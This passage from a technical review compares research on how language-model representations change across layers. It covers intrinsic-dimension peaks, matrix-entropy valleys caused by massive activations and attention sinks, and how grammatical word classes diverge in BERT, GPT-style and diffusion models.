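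Accuracy on sentence length began to fall sharply around the start of the peak. Accuracy on word content fell after the first few layers and partly recovered after the peak, perhaps because the model was preparing to output a word. Accuracy on the altered sentences generally reached its highest level during the peak and stayed there. Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments followed the same pattern.

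OPT is the most convincing case because its peak is later and narrower, and accuracy on the altered sentences also levels off later. Sentence length stays readable for more layers too. In the other models, the peak covers more than a third of the layers, so an accuracy curve could easily level off inside it by coincidence.

The tests provide less evidence about syntax in particular. Cheng and colleagues left out two tasks based on automatic parses because the results were hard to interpret, and three others because the probes scored almost perfectly at every layer. Only the swapped-word task remained as a test of syntax.

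Their control for overly powerful probes is also weaker than it looks. They shuffled the labels, found that the probes then scored at chance, and concluded that accuracy and selectivity are equivalent here. But when each example has its own random label, no probe can beat chance on new examples, even one that memorises words. Hewitt and Liang's control detects memorisation because each word keeps the same random tag wherever it appears.

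### Does meaning form at the peak or in the valley after it?

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), mainly from models of proteins and images. The protein models learned to restore masked amino acids, the units of a protein, much as BERT restores masked words. In the largest protein model, the estimated dimension rose to about 32, fell to between 5 and 7 for more than half of the layers, and rose again at the end. The image models learned to predict the next pixel, as GPT predicts the next word. In the largest image model, the estimate peaked at 32, fell to 22 about 40% of the way through the layers, and then rose to a shallower peak.

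The vectors reflected meaning most clearly in the valleys of estimated dimension. Valeriani and colleagues measured this by the share of a vector's nearest neighbours that had the same label as the vector. For distantly related proteins, this share was close to zero at the input, about 0.8 in the valley and 0.4 at the last layer. For images, the share in the larger models was highest at around the depth where the dimension was lowest. They conclude that Transformers first expand the data, then compress it into a meaningful form, and finally decode it to make a prediction.

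Valeriani and colleagues had much less evidence about language. In Llama-2-70B, the estimated dimension of sentences from film reviews had three peaks. Sentences with nearby representations were most likely to share a sentiment at the first dip, 30% of the way through the network. This result comes from one model and one dataset, and they call the analysis preliminary.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the disagreement arises partly because Valeriani and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sequence, whereas Cheng and colleagues used only the last token's vector. The type of classifier probably matters at least as much. Suppose sentiment is a single coordinate, −1 for negative reviews and 1 for positive ones, and the vectors also vary in 20 other directions with a standard deviation of 1. The average squared distance is 40 between reviews with the same sentiment and 44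 between reviews with opposite sentiments, so a review's nearest neighbours are only slightly more likely to share its sentiment than not. If a later layer removes 18 of the other directions, the averages fall to 4 and 8, and the nearest neighbours share the review's sentiment much more often. A trained linear classifier, however, could identify the sentiment perfectly at both layers.

So a model could make meaning readable at the peak and then, in the valley, remove other variation until meaning determines which texts are close together. The high accuracy that Cheng and colleagues found after the peak fits this account. Testing it would require using both kinds of classifier on the same vectors.

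### The argument that the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that the rising estimates can't be tracking intrinsic dimension. Their argument begins with what the estimators are supposed to measure. Let p(r) be the probability that a vector from the cloud falls within a distance r of a given point. The pointwise dimension at that point is the limit of

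log p(r) / log r

as r shrinks to zero. If p(r) is proportional to r², for example, the dimension is 2. With unlimited data, both the two-neighbour method and GRIDE would converge on this value.

The next premise is that the layers of a neural network are Lipschitz functions, which means that there is a limit L on how much they can stretch distances:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y|

Linear maps, the usual activation functions and normalisation steps all satisfy this condition. Self-attention satisfies it only if its inputs are bounded.

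A function with Lipschitz constant L can't raise the pointwise dimension, so a layer can bend or stretch a line but can't turn it into a filled square. All the points within a distance r/L of x end up within a distance r of f(x), so if the ball around x contains probability (r/L)ᵈ, the ball around f(x) contains at least that much. The fixed factor L doesn't affect the exponent as r shrinks, which means the dimension at f(x) is at most d.

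The true dimension therefore can't increase from layer to layer, yet the estimates do. Such estimators were already known to underestimate high dimensions, and Schulte and Rügamer confirmed this with 5,000 random points from balls of known dimension. Researchers could still compare layers if the bias were consistent, but these estimates rise while the true dimension stays level or falls, so they are unreliable even for comparisons.

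This part of the argument has a gap when the vectors come from the last token, as they do in this study and the one by Cheng and colleagues. In "my dog" and "the dog", the vector for "dog" is the same at layer 0 but different at layer 1, because attention has added information from the previous word. A function of the "dog" vector alone could not produce both results. The theorem limits the dimension of all the vectors in the sequence taken together, and the last token's vector can gain dimensions from the others. If each of 20 tokens could vary independently along one dimension, the last vector might start with one dimension and end with 20. Schulte and Rügamer mention that each vector depends on all the earlier positions, but they still treat the rise in language models as a violation of the theorem.

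Their other argument doesn't have this gap. A model has a finite vocabulary, so there are only countably many prompts of finite length, and each prompt produces one vector per position and layer. Every vector that occurs has some fixed probability c > 0, so a ball of any radius r around it has probability at least c. As r shrinks to zero, the log of the ball's probability stays between log c and 0 while log r goes to minus infinity, so the pointwise dimension, which is the limit of their ratio, is zero. This holds at every layer, including for last-token vectors, so any positive estimate of the dimension is wrong in the strict sense.

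### Why larger distances raise the estimate

If the estimates aren't measuring the strict dimension, something else must make them rise and fall consistently. Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Pythia, using 10,000 texts from Wikipedia. The vectors moved further apart with depth. In the early layers, the distances from a vector to its nearest neighbours grew by about the same amount as the distances to its 32nd and 64th neighbours.

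Adding a constant to all the distances has a very different effect from multiplying them. This is what happens to the two-neighbour estimate if every point has its nearest neighbours at distances of 1.0 and 1.1:

| Change to the distances | First neighbour | Second neighbour | Log ratio | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.095 | 10.5 |
| Multiply by 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.095 | 10.5 |
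| Add 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.049 | 20.5 |
| Add 3 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.025 | 40.5 |

Multiplying the distances to a close and a more distant neighbour by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged, while adding the same amount to both pushes it towards 1. In the later layers of the three models, the more distant neighbours moved away slightly faster than the close ones, so the ratios grew again and the dimension estimates fell a little.

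Schulte and Rügamer ruled out two explanations for the growing distances. The vectors have 4,096 coordinates at every layer, so the size of the space can't be responsible, and the average cosine similarity between texts hardly changed. The vectors did get longer, and the curve of their length closely resembled that of the neighbour distances. But longer vectors alone can't explain the higher estimates, because doubling every vector would double all the distances and leave the estimate the same.

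The spread of the variance explains the rise and fall better. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimated dimension followed almost the same curve as matrix entropy, which is high when the variance is shared evenly among many linear directions. The variance spread into more directions in the early layers and became more concentrated again in later ones.

This finding also explains why the distances grow by similar amounts. If a layer adds variation in many new directions unrelated to the old ones, any two vectors will differ by about the same amount in those directions, so all squared distances grow by roughly the same constant. If the constant is 3, distances of 1.0 and 1.1 become 2.00 and 2.05, and the estimated dimension rises from 10.5 to about 39. The growing distances are therefore compatible with a real increase in the number of directions that matter.

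### Dimension at a finite scale

One possible reply to Schulte and Rügamer is that an estimate can usefully describe a cloud at a particular scale even if it isn't the cloud's dimension in the strict sense. A printed photograph consists of finitely many dots of ink, so its strict dimension is zero, but two coordinates are enough to locate any place in it. With 10,000 texts, the distances at which the language model's vectors would be isolated points are too small to measure.

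Facco and colleagues had already argued that the strict dimension is often the wrong target. A large molecule has three coordinates for each atom, and with unlimited data an estimator should count them all. But the atoms restrict each other's movement, so the molecule can move substantially in far fewer directions. Facco and colleagues call these directions "soft" and want an estimator to count only them. Similarly, the spiral that Denti and colleagues used has noise in all three coordinates, so its strict dimension is 3, and the answer of 1 is right only at scales larger than the noise.

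The theorem about Lipschitz functions doesn't apply at a fixed scale, because the factor L becomes negligible only as the scale shrinks to zero. Take a strip 1 unit long and 0.01 wide. At a scale of 0.05 it looks like a line. A layer that stretches its width 100-fold turns it into a square, which looks two-dimensional at the same scale. This function is Lipschitz with L = 100, and the strict dimension is 2 before and after. A rising estimate in a language model could likewise mean that a layer has amplified small differences between texts that previously didn't affect the estimate.

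An estimated dimension of 40 describes a sample at a certain scale. It isn't evidence that the vectors lie on a smooth 40-dimensional surface, and it can't be compared directly with an estimate from a study that used different neighbours or a different number of texts. The estimate should also stay stable over a range of scales, which Cheng and colleagues checked for each model and corpus.

Most of their results still hold within those limits. The peak depends on word order and training, and it occurs at about the depth where classifiers reach their best accuracy. Schulte and Rügamer accept that the pattern reflects an important geometric property. They suggest interpreting it as a change in how variance is spread over linear directions, and they recommend reporting entropy alongside the dimension estimates.

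### Input embeddings at two scales

A model's input embeddings show how much the choice of scale can matter. Robinson and colleagues, whose test looks for breaks in the growth of the number of neighbours with distance, also estimated the dimension around each token separately for smaller and larger radii:

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens that fail the manifold test | Median dimension, smaller radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
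|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

Over short distances, Llemma's embeddings seem to fill all 4,096 dimensions of their space, but over longer distances their estimated dimension is 11. The estimates also vary widely from token to token, so one number describes the whole vocabulary poorly even at a single scale.

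Only about one token in a thousand failed the test, but the others may not lie on a manifold either, because a token can also pass for lack of evidence. The failures were mostly word fragments or tokens that can only begin a word. A more lenient test allows the dimension to drop as the radius grows but not to rise, so it permits a shape like a long cable, which is three-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from a distance. Pythia had no failures on this test, Llemma had one, Mistral had three and GPT-2 had 19.

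A failure doesn't rule out a manifold, because the surface could curve so sharply that it looks irregular at the distances tested. Some limit on curvature is essential, since a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if it can bend sharply enough. Robinson and colleagues had to judge from plots how much curvature to allow for.

The same problem affects the claim in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* that the vectors lie on a smooth surface from layer 1 onward. Schulte and Rügamer's result that the dimension is zero doesn't contradict this claim, since isolated points can lie on a surface.

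Robinson and colleagues give a mathematical argument that irregularities among the embeddings can persist into the output of a typical Transformer. The argument's conditions hold for Mistral and Pythia, but for GPT-2 and Llemma they hold only with the dimensions estimated at the larger radii. The team didn't test vectors from the intermediate layers, so it is unclear whether the irregularities affect the peak that Cheng and colleagues found.

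### Why manifold capacity survives the objection

Researchers find manifold capacity by testing whether planes can separate a finite set of labelled vectors, so it doesn't depend on how a cloud behaves at ever smaller distances. The theory also allows category manifolds made of separate points. A group of 50 vectors has a strict dimension of zero, but its manifold dimension can still be about 37 because this measure counts the directions in which anchor points spread at the group's actual size.

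Capacity can also rise without contradicting the theorem about Lipschitz functions. If nouns and verbs differ slightly along one coordinate, a layer can stretch that coordinate until the groups are easy to separate, without changing the strict dimension. The results for BERT's masked and visible tokens therefore hold regardless of what the estimates of intrinsic dimension measure.

The two measures can also change independently. In capacity theory, variation within a category makes that category harder to separate from others, while variation between the centres of categories generally makes them easier to separate. The estimated dimension of the whole cloud can rise with either kind of variation, so we can't infer from the peak in GPT-style models whether their categories become more or less separable there.

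## How the tokens of one text draw together and spread apart across layers

The dimension peak in GPT-style models reflects differences between texts, because each text contributes only its last token. Other researchers measure how many directions the vectors of all the tokens in a single text occupy. In GPT-style models, these vectors seem to collapse almost onto a single line in the early or middle layers and spread apart again towards the output. In BERT they stay spread out. Much of this difference probably comes from one unusually long vector per text.

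### Counting directions with matrix entropy

Suppose a text has T tokens, with vectors x₁ to x_T at some layer. The token similarity matrix K has the dot product xᵢ·xⱼ in row i and column j. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on add up to the total squared length of all the vectors, and each eigenvalue is the part of that total that lies along one principal direction. Dividing by the total gives shares that sum to one:

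pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

matrix entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

effective rank = exp(matrix entropy)

With four tokens and four equal shares, the entropy is log 4 and the effective rank is 4. With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17 and the effective rank about 1.2. At least two very different arrangements of four tokens produce those unequal shares:

| Four token vectors | Shares | Effective rank | Effective rank after subtracting the mean |
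|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lengths, all at right angles | 0.25 each | 4 | 3 |
| Equal lengths, every pair with a cosine of 0.96 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.2 | 3 |
| All at right angles, one about ten times as long as the others | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The tokens in the second row are alike, an extreme case of anisotropy. Those in the third row have nothing in common, but one vector contributes nearly all the squared length. Subtracting the text's mean vector from every token distinguishes the two cases. In the second row, this removes what the parallel tokens share and raises their effective rank to 3, the maximum for four centred vectors. In the third row, the long vector still dominates.

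### The valley in GPT-style models

Matrix entropy differs sharply between BERT-style and GPT-style models. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) measured it on Wikipedia text, without subtracting the mean, at every layer of the smaller BERT, Pythia-410M and Mamba-370M. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, while Pythia's dropped steeply in the middle layers and then recovered. Mamba, a language model that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention, had a flatter curve.

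Training produces Pythia's entropy valley. Entropy in the middle layers fell steadily as training went on, while the earliest layers soon stopped changing. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the larger ones had deeper valleys. Repeating tokens within a text lowered entropy in the middle layers, while random tokens raised it mostly in the first few layers.

Skean and colleagues interpret the valley as a useful filter that discards detail and keeps meaning. To support this, they tested each layer's vectors on 32 tasks from a standard text-embedding benchmark, which includes sorting posts by topic and judging how similar two sentences are. On nearly every task, an intermediate layer, often near the middle, beat the last one, and the average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%. Picking the best of many layers would produce a small gain by chance, but chance is unlikely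 to explain 16%.

However, Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers also beat the last layer in BERT and Mamba, which have no comparable valley, so the valley isn't needed for that gain. Voita and colleagues' results suggest that the last layers lose some context as they form a prediction, a simpler explanation that could cover all three models.

### Fourteen models with a minimum

The valley appears in many other GPT-style models. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, tested 14 of them from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families on multiple-choice questions from 12 benchmarks. For each prompt and layer, Eliasof subtracted the mean vector and calculated a token covariance map:

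C = X̃X̃ᵀ / D

The rows of X̃ are the centred token vectors, and D is the number of coordinates in each vector. The map has one row and one column per token, so it shows which parts of a prompt vary together. It can also be used to calculate the effective rank.

In all 14 models, the effective rank fell to a minimum somewhere inside the network and then rose again. This happened in 99.97% of the 19,880 combinations of prompt and model, or in 85.7% when the mean was not subtracted. The minimum can come well before the middle, as in Qwen2.5-7B, where it came about 11% of the way through the layers.

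Eliasof interprets the pattern as two stages, in which the model first compresses the whole prompt and then compares the candidate answers. This is compatible with the timing in Qwen2.5-7B, where answers read from intermediate layers were most accurate at about 74% of the depth, long after the minimum. Replacing the candidates with placeholders also weakened the connections that normally form between parts of the prompt in the late layers.

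But the comparison stage appeared even when the model was not asked to choose an answer. When Eliasof replaced the instruction to select an answer with a neutral one and kept all other tokens the same, the minimum stayed in the same place and the late connections showed no reliable difference. The late layers therefore respond more clearly to the presence of the answers than to the task of comparing them.

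The compressed layers also keep the answers distinct, so a low effective rank doesn't mean that the tokens have lost their individual content. Eliasof replaced one candidate answer with another of the same length, recorded the vectors for its tokens, and copied only those vectors into a run on the original prompt. At the most compressed layer, this made the replacement the model's preferred answer in about 10% of cases. Copying vectors from an unrelated answer had much less effect.

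Rewording the prompt, reordering the answers and even removing the correct answer left the minimum at the same layer. This is easier to explain if the minimum comes from something that happens in every text than if the model is summarising the prompt, since different content would be expected to need different amounts of compression.

### One very long vector

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, propose that massive activations cause the collapse in entropy. These are extremely large values that appear in a few coordinates of one token's vector in many GPT-style models. The token is usually the first in the text, often a special marker that carries no meaning. Across six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, the length of its vector jumped to between 1,000 and 10,000 at the layers where entropy collapsed.

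A short calculation shows why one such vector is enough. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, R the total squared length of all the others, and α the fraction of R that lies along the first token's direction. That direction alone accounts for M + αR of the total, and the largest eigenvalue can't be smaller than this. With c = M/R, the largest share is therefore at least

(c + α) / (c + 1)

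Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens whose vectors are all at right angles to one another. The first vector has length 1,000 and the others have length 1. M is then a million and R is 999, so the largest share is 0.999 and the effective rank is about 1.01. Without the first token, the effective rank would be 999, so the low value doesn't mean that the other tokens have moved closer together.

Real models come close to this extreme. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the bound nearly equalled the measured value, and the first token's squared length was far larger than the contribution from alignment. Entropy at those layers therefore depends almost entirely on the length of one vector. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a correlation of −0.9 between layer-to-layer changes in that length and in entropy, and this correlation largely follows from the formula.

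Their interventions are more informative. When they deleted what the first layer's feed-forward step adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B, that token's vector stayed within about twice the length of the others, and entropy remained between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, the vector grows in several stages. Blocking one stage removed part of the compression, and blocking all of them removed the valley.

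The recovery near the output has a similar explanation. The other tokens' vectors grow, so the first token's vector goes from more than a thousand times their length to less than ten times. Much of the apparent spreading apart is therefore a change in relative lengths. In Gemma 7B, the same imbalance arises instead because the first token's vector starts out long and the model shortens the others.

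Two more recent findings fit this account. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations appear abruptly within a single layer and keep a stable direction afterward. Eliasof measured the two steps of a layer separately at the minimum and found that the feed-forward step lowered the effective rank and attention raised it in all six combinations of model and dataset. However, Eliasof didn't remove the long vectors, so their contribution to the minimum in the 14 models is unknown. Subtracting the mean doesn't exclude them, as the four-token example shows.

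### Massive activations and attention sinks

The same first token often becomes an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the attention. Attention weights sum to one, so an attention head must distribute its full weight even when there is no useful information to move between tokens. If the weight goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero, the head's update is close to zero too. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that models use the first token this way to stop mixing information between tokens in the middle layers.

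In Llama 3 8B, sinks and massive activations disappeared together. Before the deletion, 85% to 100% of the attention heads in the affected layers gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.3, and afterwards none did. But massive activations are less closely linked to sinks than to entropy. Across models, changes in the vector's length had a correlation of only 0.58 with changes in the number of sinks, and in some models the sinks remained after the compression had gone.

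*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) separates massive activations from attention sinks more cleanly, showing that changing how a model normalises its vectors can suppress the activations while leaving the sinks in place. Normalisation ordinarily links the two because it rescales each vector before attention uses it. If a few coordinates are in the thousands and the rest are near 1, the rescaled vector is almost the same in every text. The model can learn to direct attention to this nearly constant vector, but it evidently has other ways to create a sink.

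This weakens the claim that sinks and compression have a single cause. The explanation of the entropy valley doesn't depend on that claim, because one sufficiently long vector must lower the entropy whether or not other tokens attend to it.

### Low rank and high dimension in the same layers

These results seem to contradict the peak in estimated dimension that Cheng and colleagues found across texts. The findings may be compatible, because Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of many texts, whereas entropy valleys concern the tokens within one text. A model could make different texts easier to tell apart while making the tokens of each text more alike.

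The difference in sampling can't be the whole explanation. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) estimated dimension from the tokens within each text and also found a peak in the early to middle layers. They used 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens each and four models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B). Their main estimates came from GRIDE, the method Cheng and colleagues used, and two other estimators gave similar results.

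The measure therefore matters as well as the sample. For last tokens across texts, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* found that entropy and estimated dimension rise and fall together, so only one of the four combinations shows a valley:

| Sample | Matrix entropy or effective rank | Dimension from neighbour distances |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens of one text | falls, then recovers | rises, then falls |
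| Last tokens of many texts | rises, then falls | rises, then falls |

The very long first token can explain the exception. A sample of last tokens doesn't include it, so it can't affect either measure across texts. Within a text, it dominates the entropy but barely affects the neighbour distances, because it lies too far from the other tokens to be a near neighbour of any of them and supplies only one of the 1,024 distance ratios. In the example with 1,000 tokens, effective rank falls to 1.01 while the dimension of the remaining cloud stays the same.

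One could test this by leaving out the first token and recalculating the effective rank at every layer. The deletion in Llama 3 8B, which comes close to this test, removed the valley, but entropy then stayed roughly level instead of rising to a peak. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the measures themselves. Entropy depends mostly on the directions with the most variance in the whole text, whereas neighbour distances can respond to small local differences.

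Shuffling the words has opposite effects on the two samples. Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled each text in smaller and smaller blocks, down to single tokens. The more thoroughly they shuffled a text, the higher its dimension peak. When they instead took the last tokens of short passages from the same texts, shuffling lowered the peak, as Cheng and colleagues had found.

The rise within a text makes sense because the tokens of a coherent passage share a topic and predict each other, so their vectors vary in fewer independent ways than those of a jumbled one. Replacing just 10% of the words with random ones also raised the average dimension in Llama 3, although the remaining words kept their order. Viswanathan and colleagues' explanation for the opposite effect across texts is less convincing. They attribute the low dimension of shuffled texts to a lack of shared meaning, but elsewhere they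 use weak shared meaning to explain high dimension.

Dimension within a text also correlates with how hard the text is to predict. In OPT-6.7B, texts with a higher dimension had higher surprisal, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. Cheng and colleagues reported a weak correlation between higher dimension and lower surprisal, but they compared models and corpora, not individual texts in one model. Both results can hold, because a difficult text can have a high dimension in every model even if better models have a higher peak dimension across texts.

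### What the valley means for word categories

Nouns and verbs can remain as easy to tell apart in the middle layers as elsewhere, despite the low entropy there. A linear probe can ignore the direction of the long vector and use the other directions, however small their share of the variance. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained probes to predict answers to multiple-choice questions and the sentiment of film reviews. These probes were usually most accurate between 25% and 75% of the depth, where entropy is low. Although they didn't predict parts of speech, the same reasoning applies.

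Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that compression helps with such tasks because it discards irrelevant detail. However, BERT's middle layers perform well even though their entropy stays high, which is evidence that compression isn't necessary. To show that compression helps at all, researchers would have to remove the massive activations and find that the probes got worse.

Manifold capacity should also change little if the sample leaves out the first token, because the other tokens can keep their arrangement while the first one grows. The valley is therefore not evidence that GPT-style models fail to separate words or word classes.

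### Training task or attention pattern?

Skean and colleagues attribute the difference between BERT and Pythia to autoregressive training, but the two models also differ in the direction of attention, and either could matter. In a GPT-style model, tokens attend only leftward, so an opening marker can't draw on any other token and has the same vector in every text. That makes the marker a convenient place to build a large constant vector. BERT's first token draws on the whole text, which makes a constant vector harder to maintain.

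BERT's high entropy could also come partly from its normalisation, regardless of how it was trained. BERT rescales every token's vector after each step, which makes it difficult for one token's vector to become hundreds of times longer than the rest. Pythia, Llama, Mistral and OPT rescale only the copy of the vector that goes into each step, so the vector that passes from layer to layer can keep growing. In Pythia, Skean and colleagues found only mild compression in the output of each step but a marked drop in entropy once the model added that output to the running vector, which is consistent with this explanation.

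Image models provide some evidence against normalisation as the full explanation. Skean and colleagues compared five image Transformers. AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image from the previous ones, had an entropy valley and its best accuracy in the middle layers. The accuracy of the other four, including two that learned to restore masked patches, kept improving up to the last layers. All five normalise in roughly the same way as Pythia, which suggests that autoregression explains the difference. The comparison doesn't show whether the task of predicting the next patch or the restriction on attention is responsible.

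Letting a trained model's tokens attend in both directions has no consistent effect on entropy. LLM2Vec makes this change to Llama 3 8B, then trains the model further. A version trained without labelled examples had higher entropy than the original Llama 3, while one with additional supervised training had lower entropy. The extra training evidently matters at least as much as the direction of attention.

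### Evidence from diffusion language models

Masked-diffusion language models are closer to modern GPT-style models in size and design. Like BERT, they attend in both directions and learn to restore hidden tokens, but they can also generate text by filling in a masked sequence over many passes. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compares three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: LLaDA, trained by diffusion from the start; Qwen2.5, which is autoregressive; and Dream-7B, which began with Qwen2.5's weights and then had diffusion training.

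Goel and colleagues measured how much each layer changes a token's vector by taking the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after the layer. In LLaDA, the similarity stayed above 0.95 for about the first 13 of 32 layers, so those layers hardly changed the vectors' directions. Neighbouring tokens also had similar vectors in the early layers. Qwen2.5 had no such stretch of high similarity, and its vectors varied more from one token to the next. Dream-7B closely resembled Qwen2.5, despite its diffusion training.

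They then skipped some layers and tested the models on mathematics and programming problems. The scores below are percentages of each model's score with all its layers, given as the range over four benchmarks:

| Layers skipped | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Dream-7B-base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95–108% | 48–101% | 77–94% |
| 4 | 87–100% | 50–80% | 37–47% |
| 6 | 83–97% | 8–25% | 3–6% |

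LLaDA's early layers therefore seem less essential. Cosine similarity alone would be weak evidence of this, because rogue dimensions can keep it high. The skipping test avoids that problem, but it may understate the layers' importance. LLaDA goes over the text many times while generating an answer, so later passes might correct errors that the missing layers cause.

Dream-7B is the most useful of the three models for separating the possible causes. Its resemblance to Qwen2.5 suggests that its initial autoregressive training has a lasting effect. If the current direction of attention determined the pattern, Dream-7B should resemble LLaDA instead. But autoregressive training included both next-token prediction and leftward attention, so the comparison can't show which is responsible. LLaDA and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, number of layers and developers, and LLaDA is the only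 one of the three that learned by diffusion from scratch.

Goel and colleagues didn't measure entropy or effective rank, so we don't know whether LLaDA has a valley. In all three models, they found a few tokens with extremely long vectors, often over 1,000 in length. If such a token outweighs the rest of a text in LLaDA's middle layers, entropy must be low there too. In that case, a valley would require neither leftward attention nor next-token prediction.

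A controlled experiment would train models of the same size and design on the same text and vary one factor at a time. Two-way attention rules out ordinary next-token prediction, but researchers could train a model to predict masked words while letting it attend only to the left. If this model developed a valley and an otherwise identical model with two-way attention did not, the direction of attention would be responsible.

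## Whether nouns, verbs and function words take different paths through the layers

The first token in a text behaves unusually because of its position, but a word's grammatical class could also affect how its vector changes. Nouns and verbs have meanings of their own, whereas function words such as "the" and "of" mostly connect other words, so context might reshape the two kinds in different layers. In 2026, researchers measured each word class separately and found clear differences, although many of these could arise because function words repeat so often.

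### Word classes in BERT and GPT-2

*Linguistic Profiling of Transformer Embedding Geometry* (Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta, 2026) uses tokens from a treebank of English web text, in which every sentence has a grammatical analysis. It groups them by part of speech, length, position in the sentence, distance from the word they depend on, and number of dependents. For each group, it measures isotropy and two kinds of dimension across the layers of BERT and GPT-2.

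Linear dimension is the number of principal directions needed to account for nearly all of a group's variance. Domenichelli sets the threshold at 99% in the talk slides *Investigating Representation Geometry in Neural Language Models* and pairs this measure with the two-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension. The two measures can differ widely. A coiled wire has a linear dimension of 3, because it extends in all three spatial directions, but an intrinsic dimension of 1.

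In both models, open-class words such as nouns and verbs occupied more isotropic and higher-dimensional regions than short function words did. Longer tokens and predicates with several dependents also occupied higher-dimensional regions, while modifiers that come before the word they depend on, such as "my" in "my dog", occupied lower-dimensional ones. Domenichelli and colleagues conclude that rich meaning and a central place in the sentence's grammar shape the representation space.

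These groups overlap, so they don't provide independent evidence. Many short tokens are function words, as are many modifiers that come before their heads. In an earlier experiment, Domenichelli noticed a difference between dependents that come before their heads and those that come after, and linked it partly to function words.

BERT's vectors were more isotropic than GPT-2's overall and spread over more dimensions. Domenichelli and colleagues traced GPT-2's stronger anisotropy to a compact cluster of sentence-initial tokens. A small cluster can have this effect if it lies far enough from the other tokens. Suppose one token in 15 starts a sentence, and these tokens form a cluster 3,000 units from the centre of the others. If the others are typically 100 units from that centre, the direction between the two groups accounts for about 98% of the variance.

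The cluster doesn't explain why Ethayarajh found an average cosine close to 1 in GPT-2's last layer. If one token in 15 starts a sentence, only one random pair in 225 consists of two such tokens, so their similarity to each other hardly affects the average. The large coordinates that Timkey and van Schijndel found across ordinary tokens are a better explanation.

### Eight parts of speech in four newer models

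In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) followed eight parts of speech through the layers of two masked models (ModernBERT and BigBird-RoBERTa-large) and two autoregressive models (Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B). They analysed 539 documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words one at a time and averaged the results.

To estimate dimension for one part of speech, they draw two balls around each of its tokens, with the smaller radius a fraction τ of the larger. In d dimensions, a neighbour in the larger ball has a chance of τᵈ of also being in the smaller one. If the balls contain k_A and k_B neighbours on average, then

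d = log(k_A / k_B) / log τ

For example, if the smaller radius is 90% of the larger, and nouns have on average 5 neighbours in the smaller ball and 20 in the larger, the estimate for nouns is about 13. The neighbours can belong to any word class, so the estimate describes the surroundings of nouns within the whole document rather than the shape of the noun cloud alone.

Vallisa and colleagues conclude that function words expand into higher dimensions earlier than content words and collapse sooner. The results for individual models are more varied:

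| Model | Where estimated dimension is highest |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT | function words on a broad plateau in the middle layers, content words later |
| BigBird-RoBERTa-large | all classes at layer 13, after determiners, pronouns and proper nouns decline through the first half |
| Gemma-2-2B | function words, adverbs and verbs at layer 6 and again at layers 11 to 13, nouns and adjectives later |
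| Llama-3.2-3B | prepositions at layer 4; pronouns, determiners and adverbs at layer 9; all classes at layer 15; pronouns and determiners again at layer 19 |

ModernBERT fits their conclusion best. In Gemma, verbs and adverbs follow the path of the function words rather than the nouns, and in Llama two classes of function words peak latest. But in all four models, the classes differ most in the early and middle layers and become more alike near the final layer.

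### Does the direction of attention explain the difference?

Vallisa and colleagues also measured how much each class's neighbourhoods changed, using a version of information imbalance that averages over the tokens of one class. In the masked models, the neighbours of function words stayed closest to those in the first layer. In the autoregressive models, function words changed neighbours the most, especially in the middle layers.

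They attribute this to the direction of attention. In "the dog barked", a masked model can use "dog" to update "the" from the first layer, so the relation between the two words is available almost immediately. An autoregressive model can't do this, because "dog" comes after "the". They argue that here the relation forms only once the model has processed the noun, and that the neighbourhoods of function words change at that point.

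In an autoregressive model, the vector at "the" can't change this way, because it has no access to "dog" at any layer. Only the vector at "dog" can combine the two words. Vallisa and colleagues exclude autoregressive models from another experiment for much the same reason, since a function word in these models can't absorb the meaning of the phrase it introduces.

Next-word prediction may be a better explanation. The model has to predict the next word from the vector at "the", and "the" alone gives little information about which noun will follow. If one "the" comes before "dog" and another before "economy", their vectors should move apart as the predictions form. Each may then move closer to vectors at other positions where the model predicts a similar word.

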